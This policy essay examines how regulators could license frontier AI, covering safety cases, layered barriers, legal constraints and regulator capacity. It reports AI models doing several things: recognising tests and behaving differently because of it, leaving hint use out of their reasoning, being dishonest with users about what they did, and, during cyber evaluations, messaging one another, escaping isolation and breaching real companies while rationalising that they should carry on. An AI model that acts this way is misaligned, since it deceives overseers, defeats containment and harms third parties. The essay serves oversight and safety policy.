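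OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the objection that nobody can test a model before it exists. A safety case for training can rest on containment and monitoring, which the company can test before the run begins, and on evidence from smaller runs. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run while it gathered such evidence. This kind of evidence can support a claim that the training will be safe, but it says little about whether the finished model will be. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

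The procedure is also fairly demanding. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a colleague who did not help write the safety case must look for flaws in it, assess the risk independently, and present the results in a "dissent report". The training team must respond. The chief scientist and senior leaders from research and safety then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect. Auditors must get enough access to verify the arguments.

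These are good rules, and a regulator could copy most of them. But everyone who can veto a model works for OpenAI, whose income depends on its models.

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company said that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. A team of six from Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, will spend four months inside the company testing four claims, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

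- training did not reward the model for subverting safeguards
- strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt

Together these claims form most of a trustworthiness argument, with the last one as a safeguard in case the others are wrong. Apollo will publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A regulator with legal powers could read the unedited report, which the public will not be able to see.

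### Tests that models recognise

Two of Apollo's claims depend on solving problems that are getting harder. Models can often detect tests, and people may be losing the ability to follow models' reasoning.

Needham and colleagues measured the first problem in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 92%. In the same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. It may have recognised the test in more of them without saying so.

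Whether a model recognises tests matters only if this changes its behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. OpenAI and Apollo used a new training method to cut covert misbehaviour in tests from over 10% of cases to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues cite this result as an example of reducing risk, but OpenAI and Apollo warned that the trained models also recognised tests more often, and that this explained part of the improvement. A regulator who saw only the two percentages would overestimate how much safer the models had become.

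Reading a model's reasoning could reveal whether it was behaving well only for the test. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check that text for signs of trouble, but the text can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The questions were easy enough to answer without writing much down, so the text may be more complete when a model has to plan something difficult.

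Newer models may be worse in this respect. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded in early September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company has also found that monitoring generally gets harder as capabilities grow. A safety case that relies on readable reasoning could therefore be sound for one model but not for its successor.

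OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track how often a model recognises tests and stop the run if the rate exceeds a set level. They would also keep the model's reasoning hidden from the automated graders that reward it. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out of the text while acting as before. Similarly, a company under pressure to meet the limit on test recognition could train the model to stop mentioning tests. The assessor would need to know what the company had trained the model to do, as well as how the model scored.

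Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed wrote a letter to its board, mainly about the readability of reasoning. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had co-written one of the early AI safety-case papers. OpenAI accuses the three of passing on sensitive information without following procedure, and they say they acted within their roles. Mediafax reports that a research manager at OpenAI fully agreed with their recommendations, and that the company denies dismissing people for raising concerns. Whoever is right, a dissent report is less reliable when its author isn't free to write candidly, which is one reason to have someone outside the company write another.

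### Would approval give false assurance?

These problems are the best support for Westover and Sheffield's objection that regulators would be approving dangers they cannot judge. Common Dreams quotes their warning of "safety-washing or regulatory capture". A useless approval could be worse than none, because customers, investors and legislators might relax.

How far a regulator can rely on a safety case depends on how often a dangerous model would pass. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and the assessor passes 95% of the safe ones.

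| Share of dangerous models that pass | Chance that an approved model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 8.6% |
| 95% | 10% |

Even the mediocre assessor in the second row cuts the danger by about two thirds. Approval would still do harm if it led people to take more than three times as much risk with the model. In the last row the assessor cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones, so its approval is no evidence of safety. Westover and Sheffield in effect believe that regulators are near the bottom of the table.

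Researchers can test whether assessors catch hidden faults by building a model with one and asking assessors to look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and gave it to four teams that did not know what the goal was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, did not. The experiment was small, the teams knew that something was wrong, and a stronger model might hide its goal better. But it shows that assessors can find some hidden faults, and it suggests that their level of access matters a great deal. A regulator could run such exercises regularly and publish how often its assessors failed, which would make it harder for anyone to treat an approval as a guarantee.

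Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly complains that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they damage people's judgement. He thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case exists to gather evidence about risks throughout development. Both describe real practices. The Nimrod case is an example of what Greenblatt fears, and a regulator would have to reject documents like it often enough for companies to stop writing them.

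The main reply to the false-assurance objection is that the regulator should refuse an application if its safety case fails, since the burden of proof lies with the developer. That works only if the law makes refusal the default, so that no application succeeds merely because a deadline has passed. The regulator also needs enough staff and independence to refuse applications.

Repeated applications would be another problem. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each time, a company that applies five times has a 41% chance of getting it approved. The law should therefore require a real change to the model or its safeguards before the company reapplies, and the assessor should see all earlier applications.

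Refusal also doesn't help when a bad case looks good. A regulator would refuse Heron if its tests showed harmful behaviour or if the developer had no tests, but would probably approve it if the model had recognised every test and behaved perfectly. This is the strongest part of Westover and Sheffield's objection, and it applies mostly to trustworthiness arguments, which depend on what a model would do when it thought nobody was watching. An assessor can check an inability argument by trying hard to make the model succeed, though a model that deliberately does badly could defeat this check too. A control argument is also easier to check than a trustworthiness argument, because people can attack the safeguards without relying on the model's good behaviour.

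For now, a regulator could reasonably accept a well-tested control argument for a limited use of a model, such as a 90-day deployment to a few hundred engineers. It should not accept a claim that a model can be trusted if that model is able to defeat its safeguards. Refusing these claims would in effect ban the use of such models.

OpenAI showed that a developer can refuse its own model when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model was more often dishonest with users about what it had done, and it more often went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz reports that Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. This was an easy case because the faults appeared in testing and customers would have disliked them. A regulator would have to refuse models that customers wanted and that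 had no visible faults, because the developer's evidence was too weak to rule out hidden ones.

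## Do the layers fail independently?

If a misleading safety case leads a regulator to approve a model, a layered regime still has other barriers. Monitors might notice the fault while the model is in use, an auditor might find it in the records, or the government might order a shutdown. How much protection these barriers add depends on whether the same fault defeats them too.

### The arithmetic of layering

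The case for layering rests on multiplication. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, if barriers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances. For three barriers, the formula is:

*P* = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃

If each of the three barriers fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten safety techniques with the same failure rate. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten, as often as a single technique, if they always fail in the same cases.

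Real barriers lie somewhere in between. A simple model of common-cause failure splits each barrier's failures into a shared part and an independent part. Suppose a fifth of each barrier's failures come from a fault that defeats all three. That fault occurs 2% of the time, and each barrier also fails by itself 8% of the time, so the joint failure rate is:

*P* = 0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205

This is about 2%, roughly twenty times the figure for independent barriers. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often a licence or an audit of frontier AI fails. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, with each barrier still failing one time in ten.

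| Share of failures common to all barriers | Three barriers all fail | Six barriers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Doubling the number of barriers greatly reduces the joint failure rate if they fail independently, but hardly reduces it if they share a fifth of their failures. In the second case, adding one crude barrier of a different kind would help more. A fourth barrier that failed 30% of the time but shared no faults with the others would cut the joint failure rate from about 2% to 0.6%. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that, in research, a technique that fails in unusual circumstances can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

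The formula also assumes that each barrier could stop an accident by itself, but some legal barriers can't. A shutdown order is useless until somebody notices that the model is misbehaving, so if monitoring fails, the shutdown power fails too.

### What the legal layers would share

Several layers would rely on the same tests. Heron's test results might determine whether its developer needs a licence, support the safety case, and guide what the monitoring team watches for. If Heron behaves well only because it recognises the tests, all three layers will be too lenient. Tests can also miss a fault that is quite common. Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not shown how badly its Mythos 5 model could behave. When the company later built a test that resembled a real incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.

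Using AI to check AI also makes the layers less independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, each written by a different programmer, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent replication with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, which also found substantial overlap in failures. It also reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If Heron's developer used one copy of Heron to write code and another to inspect it, the second would probably miss many of the first's mistakes.

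Most of the evidence would also come from the developer. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that every present framework depends on the developer's cooperation, and compares self-governance to a football team refereeing its own match. Outside review does not necessarily remove that dependence. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the Hugging Face breach but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded the warning signs of May and June.

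A gap in the underlying science would weaken every layer too. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, so developers, auditors and regulators may all overlook the same danger. Finally, many proposals, including the Sanders–Casar bill, put several layers under one agency. A president who pressed the agency's head to be lenient could weaken all of them at once.

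### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's safeguards for its hacking tests included an environment isolated from the internet, security software that watched for suspicious activity, and a team that responded to alerts. For its customers, OpenAI also had filters against dangerous requests, instructions that kept a model to its task, and a second model that reviewed risky actions. It left these off during the tests to measure what its models could do without them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already monitored models' reasoning during much of their training, but not during these tests.

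The isolation failed, and so did the response to early warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them. In late May, one team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical incident report, security software raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, those leading the response did not know how significant the messages were. Testing resumed two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect the new activity until 19 July.

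These failures had a partly shared cause. Running the tests without the customer safeguards was reasonable only if the isolation held, so one mistaken assumption left OpenAI with few other barriers. The tests also made the isolation more likely to fail. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not finish a task in the intended way kept looking for other ways, at a time when OpenAI most needed the isolation to hold.

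Other safeguards would probably have helped. OpenAI estimates that its customer software and instructions can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer, and that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff over a day before the breach. The company made both estimates with hindsight. If they are roughly right, the breach shows the danger of relying on one main barrier, but it is weaker evidence that a full set of barriers would have failed together.

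A release licence would have made no difference, because OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible. Conditions on internal testing would have had the best chance of preventing the breach, because they could have required OpenAI to keep its reasoning monitor running and to stop a test after an alarm like the one in June. A duty to report the events of late May might also have brought in a regulator six weeks before the breach.

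### One testing firm and four developers

Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all used Irregular, a security company that tests models before release. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that by early August, models from three of the developers had compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Google's case became public in September. OpenAI's case is separate from the Hugging Face breach, which happened in OpenAI's own environment.

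Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the fullest published account. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The report attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with Irregular. As in OpenAI's tests, the usual filters and monitoring were off. The models still had their safety training, but the false instructions gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The misunderstanding therefore broke the containment and weakened the models' restraint.

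But it does not fully explain their behaviour. In September Anthropic withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were closer to operational failures. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

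The researchers also checked which monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors reliably blocked dangerous actions as they happened, and the filters on a model Anthropic had already released would have stopped the three main incidents. A monitor that checked the model's written reasoning for recklessness missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on that reasoning's mistaken claim that the environment was simulated, so an error in the first barrier also caused the second to fail.

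Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, then found a fourth among records that the first search had missed. The fourth happened in January, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed it for six months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

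Less is public about Meta's case. In August Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta to ask what standards applied to isolating such tests, whether they were followed, and exactly when Meta detected the problem. A developer with a good safety case for the test would have answered the first question before the test began.

Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May but stopped when it recognised that they were real. That is encouraging, but a regulator should be careful about counting this restraint as a barrier, because one of Anthropic's research models also stopped, yet usually carried on with the attack when researchers reran the incident from earlier points.

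Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company was accidentally given a real company's name. Anthropic describes several different scenarios with the same open connection, so the fault probably went beyond one mistaken name. Irregular also says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that it typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. Such a short deadline could itself be a shared cause of failure, because it leaves less time both to prepare a test and to review the records.

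| Case | Safeguards in use | What failed | Shared cause | Legal layer most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Isolation, security alerts, response team | Isolation and early response | Heavy reliance on isolation | Conditions on internal testing; incident reporting |
| Anthropic | Intended isolation, safety training | Isolation and, in most cases, the model's restraint | Tester's open connection and a false instruction | Independent inspection of the test environment |
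| Meta | Intended isolation | Isolation | The same tester's fault | Independent inspection of the test environment |
| Google | Intended isolation | Isolation; the model stopped only after breaking in | The same tester's fault | Independent inspection; reports shared between developers |

A government tester would not automatically be safer. Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own tests, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. It found no resulting harm, and no model escaped its isolated environment.

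### Making the layers more independent

After the breach, OpenAI's technical report recommended several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation. A legislature could apply the same principle to the evidence behind its legal barriers. For Heron, the regulator could base the training licence on chip records and a site inspection, the safety case on tests of the model, and later monitoring on logs of its use. It could also keep some tests secret from the developer. An error in one source would then be less likely to affect every decision.

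Outside assessors need to be able to choose what they examine. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it more freedom to do so than the brief OpenAI gave it for the Hugging Face breach. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. But the agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic could decline to extend it. A regulator could remove this dependence on the company by appointing the assessor and setting the terms itself.

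Sawaf would go further by moving the function that judges a system outside the developer and connecting it to the system as it runs. That could prevent a company from overruling its own safety staff. But Irregular was separate from the developers whose models it tested, and it still left the test environment's connection open. Someone other than the firm that builds a test environment should check that it is sealed.

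Using more testing firms makes it less likely that testing faults affect every developer, but more likely that they affect at least one. Suppose four developers share one tester, which has a 10% chance of leaving a connection open for all of them. With four independent testers of the same quality, the chance that all four developers are affected falls from 10% to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is affected rises from 10% to 34%. Separate testers are therefore most useful when they check the same model, since one can catch what another missed.

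Some barriers should also work however the model behaves. Semafor reported that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Physical disconnection does not depend on a model's honesty or on a monitor's ability to interpret its reasoning. But it makes some tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. If a test needs a connection, the developer could add a barrier that responds to the model's actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. That system is also AI, so where a sealed network is possible, the system should supplement it rather than replace it.

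Incident reporting would help people find a common cause before it affected everyone. Google learned of its incidents in late July but thought it did not have to disclose them publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. If Google had reported them confidentially to a regulator, the regulator could have warned other developers within days without exposing the victims. The duty to report should also cover testing firms, because a firm that works for several developers is best placed to notice the same fault in all their tests. Reporting also depends on regular searches of the records, because people can't report incidents they haven't detected.

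### More layers and more complacency

Adding barriers can also make people careless about each one. An auditor may work less thoroughly if a regulator will review the model later, and the regulator may approve it more readily because an auditor already has. Suppose three independent barriers each fail 10% of the time, and adding a fourth makes everyone relax until each of the four fails 20% of the time, still independently. The chance that all of them fail rises from 0.1% to 0.16%, so the extra barrier has made the system less safe.

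The incidents fit this pattern, but that does not prove complacency caused them. As Anthropic acknowledges, either it or Irregular could have checked every connection before the tests, and both could have read the records more carefully. Each may have relied on the other, but the misunderstanding between them is enough to explain the lapse by itself.

This is a good argument against adding audits that repeat one another, but a weaker one against a sealed network, which stays just as secure when an audit is due. For barriers that depend on people, a regulator can test for complacency by staging an unannounced incident and seeing which team notices. The regulator should judge each team on what that team would have caught without the others. The nuclear rule against running a plant with a missing level of defence would also help, because a developer that wanted to switch off Heron's filters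 for a hacking test would first have to put another barrier in their place.

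## Could a regulator lawfully and competently use these powers?

Under the First Amendment, US courts are strictest with laws that make people get permission before they speak. They presume that such laws, called prior restraints, are unlawful. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A licence for Heron is also permission people must get in advance, so Congress's power to require one depends partly on whether a model counts as speech.

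### Whether a model is speech

The Supreme Court has never decided this question. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) covers it most fully for licensing, considering each part of a model separately. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants strict limits on AI, supervised the work. The institute calls it a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

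Mark thinks the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in ordinary programming languages and discuss them with one another. His main precedent is a 1999 appeals decision in favour of a cryptographer who used his encryption code to communicate with other scientists. The court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case and never replaced it, which weakens the precedent. Mark expects less protection for a model's weights, because nobody reads these trillions of numbers and they are closer to instructions for a machine. He expects courts to treat the text a model produces as the speech of the person using it.

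Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, is more confident that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. The first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that a model's output is speech, and the case then settled. More cases are likely. According to Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the policy analyst Dean Ball has urged lawyers to look for plaintiffs and facts that would show that creating and using frontier AI is protected expression. Mark advises legislators to draft laws as though such plaintiffs will win.

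### Licences and secret research

Even then, a licensing law could survive. Mark lists four safeguards that courts require when officials license speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. If a court thinks the law applies regardless of what the model says, it may not require these safeguards, and the law need only be substantially related to an important government interest. Testing whether Heron tries to escape its environment looks like regulation of conduct, but testing whether it will explain how to grow a pathogen concerns the content of its answers, so a court might demand a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

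Mark thinks the government could meet that standard too. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. He expects judges to accept the risk of biological weapons more readily than the risk of losing control of an AI, which they may find speculative.

The fourth safeguard conflicts with approval regulation, in which the developer has to prove that its model is safe. Mark does not resolve the conflict. One possible solution, inferred from his analysis, is for the statute to specify the evidence that every application must contain. After refusing Heron, the government would then have to prove only that the evidence was missing or failed a stated test, not that Heron was dangerous.

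Keeping research secret is much harder to defend. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone conceives them, and a similar rule for AI would let the government stop a scientist from publishing her own work. Mark finds only one case that directly tested the nuclear rule. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published similar material, the government dropped the case, and no higher court ruled on it. The judge knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark thinks a general ban on publishing AI research would fail without comparable evidence, though a ban on publishing a specific finding might survive if the government had hard proof of the danger.

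### A ban on automated AI research

Mark does not discuss a ban on AI research done by AI, and no court has ruled on one, so here too we can only infer how it would fare. Such a ban would stop the company from setting Heron to work on its successor, but its engineers could still write and publish whatever they liked. A court would probably treat that as a rule about what a company does with a machine. Mark cites several decisions that upheld limits on software because of what it does, including limits on code for making untraceable guns. A waiting period should be even easier to defend, since it only delays an internal use.

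A badly drafted ban could still fail. ControlAI's British draft would punish anyone who helps to develop superintelligence. An American version might cover a scientist who published a better way to automate experiments, and the government would then be punishing speech. Criminal laws must also give people fair notice of what they forbid. The precursor clause in the Sanders–Casar bill is open to challenge on that ground because it uses the phrase "could lead to".

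Disclosure laws can also be challenged under the First Amendment, because they compel companies to speak. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The case went to an appeals court. According to Lawfare, the same disclosure rule can be much more or less likely to survive depending on whether a judge classes it as commercial speech, and on which of two tests then applies. A licence that regulates conduct could be safer in court than a milder law that makes a company publish its views on risk.

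### Statutory authority and slow rules

Mark identifies administrative law as the main obstacle. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers in 2024. No existing agency clearly has the power to license frontier models. Hot Air (2026), a conservative commentary site, reports that Amodei's outline names NIST's testing centre as a candidate. NIST sets standards but cannot enforce them. Congress would have to state plainly that the licensing agency may refuse permission for training, internal use or release.

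An agency with that authority would still be slow to write its rules.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| White House review of the proposed rule | Up to 90 days |
| Public comment | Usually 30 to 60 days; up to 180 for a complex rule |
| White House review of the final rule | Up to 90 days |
| Approval to collect the same information from ten or more people or firms | Up to 268 days |

The first three steps can take 210 to 240 days, or 360 with a long comment period, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Mark gives 208 days for the last step, but the stages he lists add up to 268 with the final review. By then the developer might have replaced Heron.

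He wants Congress to exempt AI licensing from most of this. The law already has exceptions for military matters, foreign affairs and emergencies, and government auditors found in 2012 that agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But the comment period gives small firms, academics and critics a chance to object, and an agency that skips it will hear mostly from the large developers it meets every week. A reasonable compromise would let the agency change a threshold at once, but make the change expire after a year unless it had gone through public comment.

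A licence also gives its holder legal rights. The agency would normally have to give the company notice and a hearing before taking the licence away. However, courts have let officials seize spoiled food first and hear the owner afterwards, and Mark expects them to allow the same for a model that poses an imminent danger. He recommends licences that expire, so that no developer can claim a permanent right. He leaves open whether the government would owe a company compensation for blocking a model after the company had paid to build it. For a model like Heron, that compensation could be very large.

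### The Fable 5 order

On 12 June 2026 the American government used export controls to restrict two AI models, without a law designed for stopping a model. The Commerce Department required an export licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). It had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, according to *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (News Anyway, 2026).

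Export law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security noted. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found that the department's letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also found that Anthropic had a plausible defence, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the order mandatory preclearance with even less process than the voluntary testing scheme. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June after talks with the company, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

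Anthropic was already in a dispute with the same administration. It had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, apparently the first time an American company had received that label. One federal judge paused the designation, but an appeals court refused to do so in a parallel case. There is no evidence that the June order was a reprisal, but outsiders could not rule it out because the reasons were secret. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly objects that Amodei's outline makes the regulator a single point of failure and does not cover how to constrain the officials themselves (reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). A licensing statute could at least require officials to give their reasons in public.

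### Britain and the European Union

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare that it breaches the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Convention allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for aims such as national security. A developer would do better to challenge a particular refusal of a licence as irrational or unfair.

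In the EU, judges can annul legislation, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and the freedom to run a business as well as expression. Limits on those rights must be proportionate. The Commission's existing power to withdraw a model from the market fits within these rules fairly easily. A training licence or a ban on automated research would be more contentious, partly because the AI Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. In both places, whether the regulator would know when to refuse is a harder question than whether it could lawfully do so.

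### What other regulators have

Three American agencies already do this kind of work for other dangerous products.

| | Drugs (FDA) | Aircraft (FAA) | Reactors (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | The company, through clinical trials | The manufacturer, whose authorised staff also do some of the checking | The applicant, through design analysis and tests |
| Time for review | A target of 6 or 10 months after a 60-day filing check | Typically 5 to 9 years for a new type | Often more than 3 years; an executive order of 2025 set a limit of 18 months |
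| Who pays | Company fees cover most of the cost of drug review | Mainly aviation taxes and the general budget | Fees cover nearly all of the budget |

In all three industries the applicant pays for the tests and the agency examines the results, so an AI regulator would not need to run every experiment itself. But these agencies review products that stay in use for decades. A company can wait ten months to sell a drug whose patent lasts 20 years, but newer models may overtake a frontier model within that time.

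More funding can help a regulator review applications faster. Before 1992, new drugs commonly waited about two years for a decision. Congress then let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the wait roughly halved. But the fees came with deadlines, and Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the FDA disputed their data.

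### Staff and money

The bodies that might license AI are small compared with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in 2025 had roughly 2,800 staff and close to $1 billion a year to oversee fewer than 100 power reactors, along with other users of nuclear material. That year the EU's AI Office had somewhat more than 125 staff, only some of whom worked on general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year, which is generous for a research body. In 2024 Congress allowed the American testing institute, now a centre within NIST, up to $10 million. Budgets have probably grown since, but Anthropic alone is moving more than 100 extra technical staff to security and alignment.

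Regulators most lack technical skill. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed.

An agency that licenses frontier AI would not need to be very large. Suppose five developers each build two frontier models a year, and each model needs separate decisions on training, internal use and release. If each of those 30 decisions takes ten people three months, the agency needs about 75 assessors, and perhaps 200 staff in all with inspectors and lawyers. But if the licensing threshold were low enough to cover 1,000 models a year, even one decision per model would require 2,500 assessors, more than the agency could plausibly recruit.

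Hiring even 75 would be difficult. Ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000, and a good AI researcher can earn several times that at a developer, plus shares. Congress already lets some financial regulators pay above the usual scale, and it could do the same for an AI regulator.

### Capture

Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so an agency would have to recruit from its licensees and would lose staff back to them. It could let the licensees do part of the checking, as the FAA does with aircraft manufacturers. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found that Boeing had not told the FAA enough about a flight-control system involved in both accidents, and that Boeing employees who checked designs on the agency's behalf had faced undue pressure. Congress tightened the rules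 on delegation in 2020. An embedded evaluator whose contract the developer can decline to renew is in a similar position to those Boeing employees.

Hot Air makes the more sweeping charge that the outside auditors are separate from Anthropic in law but not in practice. Its evidence is mostly shared funders, old friendships and gossip about a small social circle, and it gives no example of an evaluator softening a finding. METR's account of the Hugging Face breach, for example, reflected badly on its client OpenAI. Still, it is reasonable to worry that people who trained together and share funders may also share assumptions, and may overlook the same danger without anyone bribing them.

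Developers can also shape the rules. Hot Air reproduces a complaint that a draft bill circulated by Anthropic's lobbyists defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundredth of what today's leading models need and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. If that is accurate, the bill would impose duties on many firms far from the frontier, which would conflict with Amodei's assurance that his proposals fall mainly on frontier companies. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold.

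### Fees, conflict rules and appeals

Fees could pay for the agency without burdening developers much. Heron's training takes 290,000 chips for 100 days, or about 700 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that costs $1.4 billion. An agency that cost $100 million a year and handled ten such models would have to charge $10 million for each, about 0.7% of the cost of training. But an agency that relied on fees from only five developers might be reluctant to offend any of them. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the fee in law, charging it regardless of the outcome, and guaranteeing the budget if a developer drops out. It should not copy the system for drugs, in which the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry every five years.

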